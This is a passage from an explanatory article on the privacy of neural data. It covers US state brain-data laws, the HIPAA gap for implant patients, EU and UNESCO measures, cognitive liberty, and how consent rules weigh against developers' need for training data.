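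California gives people only a limited right to opt out, according to Cooley's *Unlocking Neural Privacy* (2025), although the MIND Act's sponsors wrote that the first four states with brain data laws all require clear consent, in the Senate Commerce Committee's *Sens. Cantwell, Schumer, Markey Introduce Legislation to Shield Americans’ Brain Data*. California's law does cover employees, which would matter for a worker in an EEG helmet. Colorado and Montana require consent before a company collects the data, and both states, like California, let people delete it, according to Route Fifty's *States pass privacy laws to protect brain data collected by devices* (2025).

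Patients with implants may fall outside these laws. Vermont's law applies regardless of a company's revenue, so it covers small start-ups, but it exempts health information protected by HIPAA, the federal medical privacy law. Cooley's *From Maple to Mind Taps* (2026) notes that companies supplying devices through the healthcare system might qualify for an exemption. It is unclear whether HIPAA covers everything an implant's maker collects while the patient is at home, so patients with implants could have less control over their brain data than people who use meditation headbands, even though implants record in more detail.

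The EU's general data protection law doesn't mention neural data, but its stricter rules for health and biometric data probably apply. Since February 2025 the EU has also banned AI systems that manipulate people without their awareness, with an exception for medical treatment they have agreed to. In November 2025 UNESCO adopted a recommendation on neurotechnology that supports mental privacy and freedom of thought, but Stanford Law School's *Who Owns Digital Thoughts* (2026) points out that the recommendation isn't binding.

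### A right to one's own mind

Farahany wants a right to "cognitive liberty", meaning self-determination over one's own brain and mental experience. Ordinary privacy law mostly governs how companies handle data. Her right would first address whether anyone may look at a person's brain activity or interfere with it at all. She also argues that rules made in one country will influence what other governments think they are allowed to know about a person's mind. An act passed by the Vermont Legislature (2026) uses similar language, recognising rights to mental and neural data privacy, to freedom of thought, and to change one's mind about using neurotechnology.

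The maker of a speech implant could keep a transcript of everything a user says through it. For someone who uses one every day, as Harrell does, that would include many private conversations. This is a more ordinary risk than mind-reading. An electrode sheet over the brain's hand area mostly records attempted movement and is poorly placed to pick up what someone believes.

Developers can reply that strict limits would slow the improvement of the decoders that patients depend on. According to Axios, GAO has also warned that giving patients more control could limit developers' ability to improve their algorithms. Cooley's *The MIND Act* (2025) adds that much neural data is benign by itself, but Cooley is a law firm that advises technology companies and so has some interest in this view.

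The reply is somewhat persuasive while so few people have implants. NeuroXess has at most 12 patients with the full system, so if one refused to share recordings, the company would lose around a twelfth of its data or more. Removing names is not an easy solution, because neural data is often harder to anonymize than other health information, according to Mass General Brigham's *Protecting Brain Data Amid Rise in Neurotechnologies*.

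But a patient's own decoder is trained on that patient's recordings, and nearly everyone would agree to that use. Strict consent rules would mainly slow the development of the shared models, whose benefit nobody has yet measured. Platt suggests separate consents for treatment, research and AI training, each of which the patient could withdraw later. A company could then keep improving one patient's device without gaining the right to reuse the recordings for anything else.

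The developers' argument gives employers little support. A worker in a monitoring helmet has no lost function to restore, so slower progress in decoding would do that person little harm.
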